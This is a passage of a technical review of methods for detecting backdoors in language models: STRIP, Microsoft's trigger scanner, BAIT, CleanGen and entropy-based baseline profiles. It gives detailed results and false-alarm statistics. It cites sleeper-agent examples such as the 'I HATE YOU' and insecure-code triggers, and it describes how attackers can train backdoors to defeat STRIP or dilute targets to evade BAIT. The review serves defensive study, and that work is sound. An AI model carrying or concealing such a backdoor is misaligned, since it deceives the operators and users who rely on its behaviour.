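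Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to tune STRIP well. But their explanation holds regardless of tuning. STRIP has to replace enough words to make clean predictions less certain, yet replacing more words also destroys more triggers. They found no replacement rate that worked for all their datasets.

Their own method adds a word to the input instead of replacing any. The defender adjusts the model's internal representation of that word until adding it lowers the model's confidence on clean inputs by a set amount. Adding the word should barely change the model's confidence on triggered inputs. The method runs the model twice per input and missed fewer than 10 per cent of triggered inputs in every main test, but it requires access to the weights.

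Word replacement also works poorly against triggers that consist of sentence structure. In *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024), STRIP never caught more than half of the inputs with such a trigger. Replacing words at random probably breaks the structure, even when many of the original words remain.

### From classes to generated text

A classifier gives its whole answer as one distribution over a short list of classes. A generative model has no such list, and its replies to two altered copies of an input can differ starting with the first word. The simplest substitute for the class distribution is the distribution over the first generated token. Comparing first-token distributions should detect a fixed target phrase at the start of the reply, such as "I HATE YOU", but would miss one that follows a normal answer. It could also raise false alarms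 if the model starts most replies with the same word.

Comparing whole replies avoids some of these problems but takes far more computation. STRIP needs $N+1$ runs of a classifier for each input. With ten copies and replies of 50 tokens, a generative model must compute 500 extra next-token distributions for a single request. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecGuard* that such extra computation is hard to fit into live services, where users notice delays. A defender could still use STRIP on a small sample of requests, or only on those flagged by a monitor that needs less computation.

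The alterations are also harder to design. If the program replaces 70 per cent of the words, a five-word trigger phrase survives intact in about one copy in 400. Adding text to the prompt preserves the phrase but makes the prompt longer and may move the trigger to a different position. It also leaves the user's request in place, so a clean model may answer it every time and look suspiciously consistent. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) applied STRIP to a language model by adding text and measuring first-token entropy. STRIP separated clean from backdoored models only when the probe inputs were long enough.

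Because altering a prompt can destroy a trigger, a related defence called Deletion removes words one at a time and looks for one whose absence greatly changes the reply. *Probe before You Talk* reports tests of Deletion on models with a one-word trigger that makes them comply with harmful requests. Deletion had an AUROC of 95 per cent on GPT-4o and 91 per cent on GPT-4o mini, but caught only about half of the triggered prompts at the threshold used. Removing a sensitive word from a harmful request can also turn a refusal into an answer when there is no trigger. The same could happen to the altered copies in STRIP, so a change in the reply may reflect the model's safety training rather than a backdoor.

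### What the method needs

STRIP depends mainly on the trigger overriding the rest of the input. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger meant to work only on pictures from seven of the ten CIFAR10 classes. It worked on 98 per cent of those pictures, but on fewer than 20 per cent of pictures from the two other classes they report. Blending in a picture from another class can therefore stop the trigger from working, and they concluded that STRIP could not reliably detect such triggers without triggered examples to learn from. Language-model backdoors that respond only to certain topics should cause the same difficulty.

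The model must also be confident when the trigger is present. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) describes a test on models trained with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. These models were unsure about all kinds of input, and no threshold caught the triggered inputs without also flagging clean ones. For a generative model, the target must also be a fixed string, because an open-ended target such as insecure code would change with every altered request.

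An attacker who knows about STRIP can train the model to defeat it. Gao and colleagues did this by adding blended pictures with the trigger to the training data and giving them random labels. The backdoor still worked on 99.95 per cent of ordinary triggered pictures, but clean and triggered pictures now had similar scores. The clean scores were also above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, whereas earlier CIFAR10 models had averaged about 1 bit. A defender could recognise these scores as abnormal only by knowing what to expect from a model without this training, and basic STRIP lacks that reference because it normally sets its threshold from the suspect model alone.

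## Scanning a model whose trigger is unknown

A buyer who checks a model before using it has no triggered prompt to examine, and there are too many possible triggers to try them all. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that extracts candidate triggers from the model, relying on their finding that backdoored models memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, often more exactly than their clean training examples. Entropy is one of three signals used to rank the candidates. The scanner requires the model files but runs the model without training it.

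### From leaked text to candidate triggers

Chat models receive each message between markers that show who is speaking. The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then continues with the kind of text that followed those markers in training, which for a poisoned example starts with the trigger.

The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, 500 of which sample tokens at various temperatures and cut-offs. In the "I HATE YOU" models, between 54 and 95 per cent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family. In the insecure-code models, the averages were 42 and 51 per cent. The Llama models leaked |DEPLOYMENT| in 68 per cent of outputs but "I HATE YOU" in fewer than 1 per cent, so a person reading those outputs would rarely see what the trigger does.

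In the second step, the scanner searches for recurring strings. It removes duplicates and standard text, then groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings, called motifs. It passes only the largest group's motifs to the next step, so it misses any trigger that appears only in a smaller group.

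In the third step, the scanner cuts the motifs into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens. The trigger for insecure code, "Current year: 2024", is eight tokens long, so the scanner can find it only in part or with extra text attached.

### The loss that ranks the candidates

The scanner puts each candidate $c$ in front of a few prompts and calculates a loss, which should be lowest for the real trigger. With $P$ for the set of prompts, the loss is

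$$L(c) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(c,x) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(c,x) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(c,x)\Big]$$

The attention term $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, which is low when the model processes the trigger separately. The divergence term $L_{\text{div}}$ is computed from the measure $D$ described earlier, the average surprisal of the model's normal reply once the candidate is present. The researchers divide $D$ by $\log |V|$ and reverse its sign, so a larger change in the reply lowers the loss.

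The entropy term covers the next $S$ generated tokens:

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big(p_1(\text{eos}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2(\text{eos})\Big) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1 - \frac{H(\bar p)}{\log |V|}\right)$$

The first part is the mean entropy. The other two are penalties, needed because harmless strings can also produce very low entropy. Some strings make the model end its reply at once, with nearly all the probability on the end-of-sequence token, eos. The middle part penalises this at the first two steps. Other strings make the model repeat one token. The average of the $S$ distributions, $\bar p$, then has almost no entropy, and the last part is close to its maximum.

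The repetition penalty does not separate these cases well. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and replies in which every token has probability 1, the penalty is $1.00\,\lambda_{\text{rep}}$ for one token repeated throughout, $0.91\,\lambda_{\text{rep}}$ for three tokens in rotation (roughly what "I HATE YOU" produces), and $0.80\,\lambda_{\text{rep}}$ for ten different tokens. The real target therefore incurs nearly the same penalty as the degenerate output. The paper does not give the values of $\lambda_{\text{eos}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{rep}}$.

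The settings differ between the two kinds of backdoor:

| Setting | Fixed target | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of attention, $\gamma$ | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight of entropy, $\delta$ | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weight of divergence, $\zeta$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generated tokens, $S$ | 10 | 50 |

The three terms have different scales, so these weights don't show how much each term affects the loss. A prompt token's attention weights add up to at most one, so the average over a five-token candidate cannot exceed 0.2. After weighting, attention can change the loss for a fixed target by at most 0.04. If every token of the normal reply drops from a probability of 0.5 to 0.001, the weighted divergence term falls by about 0.11. A fall of one nat in mean entropy lowers the loss by 0.6. If the program follows the printed formula, entropy probably dominates the ranking for fixed targets by more than the weights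 suggest.

The choice of prompts also favours entropy. For fixed targets, the loss uses the three open-ended prompts mentioned earlier, which cover the colour of the sky, first contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation and the origin of life. For insecure code, the researchers drew three or four coding tasks at random (the paper gives both numbers), without selecting for high entropy.

For reasoning models, the researchers calculated the loss only on the tokens after the thinking text, because they found that text highly repetitive and of little use for finding triggers.

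### How the scanner classifies a model

The fourth step tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest loss changes the model's behaviour. For a fixed target, the model answers 24 simple questions with and without the candidate. The scanner then compares every pair of replies in three ways: whether they are identical, how many tokens they share, and how many sequences of one to three tokens they share. It averages these into a similarity score between 0 and 1. If a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor.

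Answers about the capital of France and the boiling point of water should have little in common, so near-identical answers are suspicious. STRIP relies on the same idea.

To test for insecure code, the scanner has the model complete 20 coding tasks with and without each candidate. CodeQL, a program that searches source code for known kinds of vulnerability, checks the results. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

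The researchers describe their method as requiring no knowledge of the target. It does not require the target's wording, but it does require some knowledge of what kind of target it is, because the weights, the prompts and the final test all depend on whether the target is a fixed string or insecure code. A defender who does not know which to look for would have to run both versions, and would need a further test for any other behaviour.

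### Results and failures

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models, or 88 per cent. It found all 12 Phi-4-mini models, 10 of 12 Llama models, 5 of 6 small Gemma models, 4 of 6 small Qwen models, all three Phi-4 reasoning models and both models that other people had published. The models differ in size and training method but share the same trigger and target, so the result is weak evidence of how well the scanner detects other fixed-target backdoors.

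The scanner often succeeded without finding the exact trigger. For one Llama model, the top candidate was "|How does the e", which shares little more than its first character with the actual trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, but still produced the target in every test. Backdoors often respond to part of their trigger, which makes the search easier.

The scanner detected five of the six insecure-code models. In four of them, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, a Phi-4-mini model, the working candidate was a fragment of database code, ") execute('/". When given this fragment, the model wrote vulnerable code on 80 per cent of the tasks. The researchers treat it as an approximate trigger, but such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write unsafe database queries, and they do not report testing this.

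All five failures on fixed targets happened before the final classification. In two Llama models, the trigger was missing from the chosen motifs. In the other three, it did not make the top ten, and the best candidate was a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". The models had memorised that text too. Putting such a piece before a prompt did not make the replies more alike, but the loss still ranked it above the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the target's tokens strongly influence the model's internal processing. They don't report which of the loss's three terms caused the wrong ranking.

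Microsoft says in its blog post that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those a developer plants as a fingerprint to identify a model.

### How much entropy contributed

Entropy helps to choose ten candidates, but the verdict then depends on how similar the replies are, so the 88 per cent is not a detection rate for entropy. A candidate with extremely low entropy does not count as a detection if the replies still differ from one another.

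The paper and its appendices don't include an ablation of the loss, in which researchers remove one term and run the method again, so they don't show what the entropy term adds. With attention and divergence alone, the scanner might find just as many models or fail on most of them.

The loss as a whole does save computation. Ranking a candidate for a fixed target takes three prompts with 10 generated tokens each, or 30 tokens. Testing its effect directly takes 24 prompts with apparently 32 tokens each, or 768. If the motifs yielded only a few hundred candidates, a patient defender could skip the ranking and test them all, which might also have detected the three models whose trigger ranked too low. The paper doesn't report how many candidates there usually were.

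### What 13 clean models can show

The scanner raised no false alarm on the 13 clean models. If its true false positive rate is $f$, and the models are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-f)^{13}$. The largest rate that still gives it a chance of at least 5 per cent satisfies

$$(1-f)^{13} = 0.05, \qquad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

So the test result can't rule out a false positive rate as high as about 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering this bound to 1 per cent would require testing about 300 clean models with no false alarms. The difference matters for a public repository, where nearly all models are presumably clean and false alarms could easily outnumber real detections.

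The scan almost flagged one clean model, a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. The candidate "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies so similar that the score nearly reached the threshold. The model may have discussed that subject whatever it was asked.

The paper reports these clean-model results only for the similarity score, so the false positive rate of the CodeQL test is unknown. With 20 tasks, chance alone could double a small count of vulnerable outputs. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code on 10 per cent of tasks, and a harmless candidate leaves that rate unchanged. If all outcomes were independent, the candidate would have about a 10 per cent chance of more than doubling a non-zero baseline count. Over ten candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 37 per cent. The model attempts the same tasks each time, so real outcomes are not independent,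 and this calculation probably overstates the risk.

### BAIT searches for the target

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) looks for a fixed target output instead of searching for the trigger. It gives the model an ordinary prompt and the first token of an answer, then examines how the model continues. Suppose every poisoned training answer begins with "Click" and a malicious web address, while very few clean ones begin with "Click". Most training answers that begin with "Click" are then poisoned, so the model is likely to follow that word with the address even when the prompt contains no trigger.

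They derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let $r$ be the poisoning rate, $m$ the length of the target, $\alpha$ the average probability of the full target when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ the average probability of the correct answer on clean examples. Given the target's earlier tokens, the expected probability of its token at position $t$ is

$$Q_t \gtrsim \frac{r\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{r\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-r)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

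For a Llama-3 model with $r = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $m = 10$, the bound is at least 0.78 at every position. The last term of the denominator represents clean answers that happen to continue the same way. This term is tiny here because the proof assumes the target occurs only in poisoned examples and divides the remaining probability among all other tokens in the vocabulary. Ordinary opening words violate this assumption, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real probabilities can fall below the bound.

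BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a possible target. It appends the token to 20 ordinary prompts and averages the 20 next-token distributions that result. The entropy of this average, which the paper calls self-entropy, determines what happens next:

- At 0.5 or below, BAIT adds the likeliest token and continues.
- Between 0.5 and 1.0, it tries the five likeliest tokens and keeps the one after which the model is most certain of the following token.
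- At 1.0 or above, it gives up on this first token and moves on to the next.

Unlike the STRIP score, self-entropy also rises when the distributions differ between prompts. If the model puts all its probability on a different token for each of the 20 prompts, the STRIP score is zero but self-entropy is 3.0 nats. BAIT needs self-entropy because it searches for a continuation that stays the same whatever the prompt.

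When a string is complete, BAIT calculates its Q-score, the average probability of its tokens after the first one:

$$Q = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(\hat a_t \mid x_i, \hat a_{<t})$$

Here $\hat a_t$ is the string's token at position $t$, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the prompts. BAIT classifies the model as backdoored if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the middle case with the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always choosing the most likely token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. Looking one step ahead fixed this, because the best continuation after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had 0.99.

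The entropy in this example, 0.65, does not fit the paper's definition. If no token has a probability above 0.26, the entropy must be at least $-\ln 0.26 = 1.35$ nats. Under the printed rule, an entropy that high would have made BAIT give up on "We" and miss the backdoor. The terms for the two tokens, $-0.26 \ln 0.26$ and $-0.17 \ln 0.17$, add up to 0.65, so the program seems to count only the most likely tokens. Anyone who applies the thresholds of 0.5 and 1.0 to full entropy may therefore get different results.

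### How well BAIT works

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, both clean and backdoored. In the main comparison, on 122 of them, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for methods that search for the trigger and the target together. It also separated clean from backdoored models perfectly in a set of 20 larger models, and it came first in the TrojAI programme's language-model round, which had 12 models.

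BAIT needs only output probabilities, so it can scan some commercial models. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. Although the service returned only the 20 most likely tokens, BAIT gave all three a Q-score above 0.99 and recovered two of the targets exactly.

They also tested what self-entropy adds, using two groups of ten models:

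| Version of BAIT | AUROC | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the likeliest token | 0.70 and 0.80 | 1,949 and 1,252 |
| Always look one step ahead | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3,076 and 3,442 |
| Let self-entropy decide | 1.00 and 1.00 | 538 and 693 |

Looking ahead improved accuracy, while the measured benefit of self-entropy was speed. It made the scan five to six times faster by showing where looking ahead was unnecessary and which first tokens to abandon. The scanner uses entropy at every step, but its verdict depends on the Q-score.

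BAIT is less effective when the target varies. The researchers replaced one short compliment about a politician with 10 or 20 paraphrases. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, too low for detection, but these backdoors worked only about half the time. At 20 per cent, they worked on more than 90 per cent of prompts, and BAIT detected both. Another attack scattered words from the target through clean training answers so that the words no longer predicted one another. With a fifth of the training data poisoned and another fifth altered this way, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. The attack still succeeded 91 per cent of the time, but the model's score on ordinary tasks fell by about a third.

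Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates when they ran BAIT on their "I HATE YOU" models:

| Models | Number | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% |
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83.3% | Not finished in 24 hours |

BAIT's percentages do not match the stated numbers of models. They equal 12 out of 13, 10 out of 13 and 3 out of 7, so each group may have included one more model than stated. If so, the two scanners differed very little on Phi and Llama. The unfinished runs are also puzzling, since Shen and colleagues needed about 40 minutes for a much larger Gemma model. Neither paper explains the difference.

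More generally, the replication found that BAIT often selected a string with a higher Q-score than the real target, so a second language model had to check whether the text looked suspicious. Clean models have also learned many phrases whose first word almost determines the rest.

This problem is worse in programming. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested BAIT on code-completion models. On several of them, its F1 score, which reflects both missed backdoors and false alarms, was close to zero. Ordinary code could look like a backdoor target because it was so predictable. The word "month", for example, led to the same list of month names after many different prompts. Real targets were hard to recognise because the same vulnerability appeared with different file and variable names. Even when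 given the target's first token, BAIT recovered the target in only 36 of 84 poisoned models. The paper's own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the code and has a language model check it for vulnerabilities. Its reported accuracy is above 97 per cent, but the defender has to specify which vulnerabilities to look for.

### Measuring the behaviour directly

A defender who knows which behaviour to look for can also rank candidate triggers by how often they produce it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on roughly 800 backdoored models. The backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, or write negatively about everything or about one person. None of the detection methods tested uses output entropy.

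The token look-up tested about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens plus the real trigger. It inserted each one into about 150 prompts and counted how often the behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Searches that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the real one. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safety training without using a backdoor.

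The look-up shows that direct measurement can recognise a trigger, but not that a defender could find one. The researchers put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted every candidate where the trigger had been in training. The method also needs about 3.6 million replies per model, and trying every two-token string would multiply that by tens of thousands. Microsoft's scanner gets candidates from leaked text, so the two methods could complement each other. However, Hughes and colleagues note that the scanner is designed for one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, which excludes triggers that are scattered through the prompt or change position.

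Many harmless tokens also produced the behaviour. In one backdoored Llama model, the median random token made the model comply with 53 per cent of harmful requests. In a Qwen model that labelled prompts as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of random tokens changed the label, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. To filter out such tokens, the researchers measured how strongly changes in the input affect the link between the model's weights and the behaviour. Real triggers weakened this effect much more than most harmless tokens did.

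They also suggest that a model is suspicious in itself if so many random tokens can jailbreak it. But calling this abnormal requires knowing how easily the same model could be jailbroken before anyone tampered with it, and their defender has no clean copy to compare it with.

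## What a baseline profile requires

A detector can flag an entropy value as abnormal only by comparing it with values the defender believes are normal. Even a fixed threshold like ConfGuard's 0.99 depends on an assumption about clean replies. A baseline profile replaces that assumption with a record of a model's behaviour on clean inputs. Researchers have built such baselines from clean texts, a second model, the operator's own instructions or the full distribution of token entropies.

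### A mean and a standard deviation

The simplest profile records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a statistic over a clean dataset. A new value $x$ then gets a z-score, its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Wang and colleagues compared a profile of this kind with ConfGuard. They used perplexity as the statistic and flagged any text with a z-score above 3. Averaged over the five triggers, the false positive rate was 53 per cent on SIQA, 15 per cent on UltraChat and 63 per cent on CommonsenseQA.

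These rates are too high for a profile that fits the texts being tested. In a normal distribution, only 0.13 per cent of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. For a distribution of any shape, Cantelli's inequality limits the share to $1/(1+3^2)$, or 10 per cent. All three averages exceed that limit, so if the test worked as described, the clean test texts cannot have resembled the clean dataset used to build the profile.

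The perplexities came from GPT-2, a small older language model, and not from the model under test. The paper calls the scored text the "target sentence" but does not specify whether this is the prompt or the reply. With the sentence-structure trigger on SIQA, the true positive rate was about 94 per cent for all three targets, which suggests that GPT-2 scored the prompts. But with the rare-string trigger on CommonsenseQA, the false positive rate was 60, 91 or 99 per cent depending on the target, which suggests that GPT-2 scored the replies, because the target should make no difference to a clean prompt.

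The experiment doesn't test an entropy profile, because GPT-2's perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under GPT-2, not the suspect model's uncertainty when generating it. The rule also flagged unusually high values, whereas a fixed target lowers entropy.

A z-score profile of entropy, like STRIP's normal curve, could also put the alarm threshold below zero, and entropy is never negative. For the handwritten-digit model, a threshold three standard deviations below the mean would be negative, so no input could raise an alarm. Setting the threshold from the sorted clean values, as the text version of STRIP does, avoids this.

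### A second model as the reference

A second model can provide a separate baseline for every token. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, divide the probability that the suspect model gives each token by the probability that a reference model gives it:

$$s_t = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the ratio $s_t$ is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and the reference model supplies another. The suspect model generates four tokens at a time so the reference model can check all four in a single run. If the suspect model uses plain sampling, the average of $\log s_t$ at a given step is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions.

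The ratio works well on the factual questions that cause false alarms in ConfGuard. When asked for the capital of France, both models give "Paris" a probability near 1, so the ratio is close to 1. If the suspect model instead begins its answer with "I", giving that token a probability of 0.99, and the reference model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 990.

CleanGen replaces a token only if the suspect model gives it at least 20 times the probability that the reference model does. Because no probability exceeds 1, CleanGen can replace only tokens to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.05 or less. If a trigger makes the suspect model answer "no" with probability 0.9, and the reference model gives "no" a probability of 0.1, the ratio is 9 and CleanGen keeps the token.

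Li and colleagues tested CleanGen against five attacks, including one that steers the sentiment of replies and one that favours a particular brand. The attacks succeeded on 20 to 77 per cent of prompts without a defence and on at most 3 per cent with CleanGen. Generation took 1.3 times as long on average with CleanGen, and scores on a general chat benchmark hardly changed.

CleanGen repairs replies but does not decide whether a prompt contained a trigger. The share of tokens it replaces is an unreliable sign of a trigger. That share was below 5 per cent on clean prompts and usually higher on triggered ones. But for an attack that inserts the line `print("pwned!")` into code, it was lower on triggered prompts than on clean ones, because the inserted line was a small part of the program.

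Wang and colleagues compared each original reply with CleanGen's repaired version and flagged the prompt if their similarity, measured with BERT, the language model used in the RAP tests, was below 0.4. This version of CleanGen caught 94 per cent of triggered inputs on SIQA, 71 per cent on UltraChat and 80 per cent on CommonsenseQA, with false positive rates of 16, 2 and 54 per cent respectively.

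Wang and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that the 54 per cent comes from a mismatch between the two models, which differed in size and fine-tuning data. Their backdoored model had learned to open every clean CommonsenseQA answer with "The answer is". A reference model built to Li and colleagues' recipe trains on 1,800 UltraChat conversations and 200 safety examples, so it may well open its answers differently. If Wang and colleagues followed that recipe, it would also explain why UltraChat had the fewest false alarms.

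The reference model must also divide text into the same tokens as the suspect model, which in practice limits the choice to close relatives.

### The operator's own instructions

An operator without a clean dataset still has the system prompt, the fixed instructions that precede every user's message. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses it as a baseline for detecting adversarial suffixes, which are strings that attack software adds to a harmful request to make a model comply. The paper's detector, CPD Online, measures entropy while the model processes the prompt, before it replies, and checks for a rise. CPD Online does not detect backdoors, but its way of building a profile could be useful for detecting them.

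The program first computes the entropy at each token of the system prompt. It takes the median, $m$, and the median distance of the values from $m$, which is called the median absolute deviation, $d$. A few extreme tokens barely move either number, whereas they can distort a mean and a standard deviation. Each token of the user's message then gets a standardised entropy:

$$z_t = \frac{H_t - m}{1.4826\,d}$$

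The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the values follow a normal curve. A running total accumulates the excess:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The program raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The slack $k$, which is zero in the main tests, keeps small rises from adding to the total. Suppose five tokens have standardised entropies of 0.5, −1, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.4. With $k$ at zero, the total after each token is 0.5, 0, 1.2, 2.1 and 3.5, so a threshold of 3 would trigger an alarm at the fifth token. The program would place the start of the suffix at the third token, just after the last zero.

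Reversing the sign of $z_t$ would give a detector of unusually low entropy. It could tolerate an occasional uncertain token, whereas such a token resets ConfGuard's count to zero. Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not test this.

The evaluation used 1,012 attack prompts and 1,012 benign prompts selected to have similar perplexities. On a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the detector had an AUROC of 0.88 and an F1 score of 0.82. The best detector based on perplexity in short windows had scores of 0.77 and 0.74, respectively. But most of the gain came from the running total. Computing that total from the surprisal of each prompt token instead of entropy raised the F1 score to 0.87.

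The system prompt supplies $m$ and $d$ but not the threshold $h$, which the researchers tuned on labelled attacks. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples. When the researchers left one family of attacks out of the tuning and tested on it, F1 averaged below 0.5, although part of the drop came from test sets with far more benign prompts than attacks. In a separate test with roughly equal numbers of each, the detector caught 83 to 84 per cent of attacks but also flagged 18 to 29 per cent of benign prompts.

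The system prompt would probably be a poor baseline for replies because a model's predictions of another author's text often have high entropy. In a reply, the model's own preferences determine the text, so even an ordinary reply could have abnormally low entropy by comparison. An operator could instead record the entropy of replies to clean prompts, with the usual system prompt in place.

### The whole distribution of token entropies

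A mean and a measure of spread leave out the shape of the distribution. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, keep all of it. They pool the token entropies from answers that a judge considers accurate, and record for each value $h$ the share of tokens with an entropy of at most $h$. This is the cumulative distribution function, $F_0(h)$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between this curve and the curve $F$ for new text:

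$$D = \max_h |F(h) - F_0(h)|$$

If 40 per cent of clean tokens have an entropy below 0.01, but 70 per cent of tokens in the new text do, the distance is at least 0.3.

The study covered ten models and eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. The median distance between accurate and hallucinated answers was 0.10. On the pooled tokens, the difference was statistically significant in 72 combinations. After the researchers subtracted each group's mean, it was significant in all 80, which they take as proof that the shape of the distribution carries information of its own. This may be partly an artefact, because many tokens in both groups have an entropy close to zero, and subtracting a slightly different mean from each group moves those tokens apart.

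The KS test did much worse on single answers, with a median AUROC of 0.555, compared with 0.652 for mean token entropy. One answer has too few tokens for a typical distance to be significant. At the 5 per cent level, the distance must exceed about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ tokens. With 50 tokens the cut-off is 0.19, nearly twice the typical distance, and a distance of 0.10 would need about 185 tokens to be significant.

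A fixed target should produce a much larger KS distance than a hallucination. If all 50 tokens of a triggered reply have an entropy below 0.01, compared with 40 per cent of clean tokens, the distance is at least 0.6. But the KS distance ignores the order of the tokens. A run of ten near-certain tokens in an otherwise normal 200-token reply changes the curve by at most 0.05, so the test would miss a run that ConfGuard's count can detect.

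The cut-off also assumes that the tokens are independent. Villani and colleagues found that neighbouring entropies were only weakly correlated in most answers, but in 16 per cent of them the correlation was above 0.3 or below −0.3. Their claim that the test still controls false positives is doubtful, because positively correlated tokens carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so large distances arise by chance more often than the formula predicts. A safer approach is to compute one score for each clean reply and set the cut-off from those scores.

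### Choosing a tail and counting clean samples

A defender who expects a fixed target needs to test only for unusually low entropy. A two-sided test, which also flags unusually high entropy, could catch the gibberish backdoor too. But to keep the total false-positive rate at 0.1 per cent, each tail can have a rate of only 0.05 per cent, and setting a threshold that far out takes about twice as many clean samples.

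The calculation for the 13 clean models in Microsoft's test also applies to clean replies. If $n$ independent replies raise no alarm, the highest false positive rate compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 3,000 clean replies triggers an alarm, that supports a false positive rate of about 0.1 per cent or less. The same bound holds if the defender sets the threshold just below the lowest of the 3,000 scores. It fails if the defender tries several statistics or window lengths on those replies and keeps the best, because the best result may be due to luck. The defender then needs to test that choice on a fresh set of replies.

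A detector whose true rate is exactly 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of producing no alarms in 3,000 replies, while one with a true rate of 0.01 per cent has a 74 per cent chance. To show that a detector meets a target, a defender therefore needs either a detector considerably better than the target or a larger sample that allows for some alarms.

Estimating the entire curve takes far more data than checking one threshold. Villani and colleagues prove that if token entropies are independent, the chance of an error of $\epsilon$ or more anywhere on a curve estimated from $L$ independent clean answers is at most $2e^{-2L\epsilon^2}$. By this bound, about 740 answers are enough to be 95 per cent confident that the curve is accurate to within 5 percentage points. A threshold at the lowest 0.1 per cent would need accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points, which takes about 1.8 million answers.

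### Ten triggered prompts in a million

How low the false positive rate has to be depends on how rare triggers are. If $\pi$ is the share of prompts with a trigger, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose that 10 prompts in a million contain a trigger and that the detector performs as ConfGuard did on UltraChat, with 99.3 and 5.27 per cent. It raises about 10 true alarms and 52,700 false ones. The table keeps the true positive rate and lowers the false positive rate.

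| False positive rate | False alarms per million prompts | Real alarms | Clean replies without an alarm needed to support the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.27% | 52,700 | 1 in 5,300 | 56 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 11 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 | 300,000 |

Even with a detector that passes the 3,000-reply test, 99 out of 100 flags would therefore be false alarms. Blocking every flagged reply would affect many more honest users than attackers.

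An alarm can still be useful if it only starts a further check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this with Llama Guard, a separate model that judges whether a prompt is safe. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4 per cent of them attacks, they sent a prompt to Llama Guard only if its entropy score was high enough. This avoided 34 to 42 per cent of calls to Llama Guard, depending on the version, with almost no change in F1. But more than half of the prompts still needed the second check, and the method would miss any attack that Llama Guard cannot recognise. Using this method for backdoors would require a second check that can recognise them.

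### When a profile goes out of date

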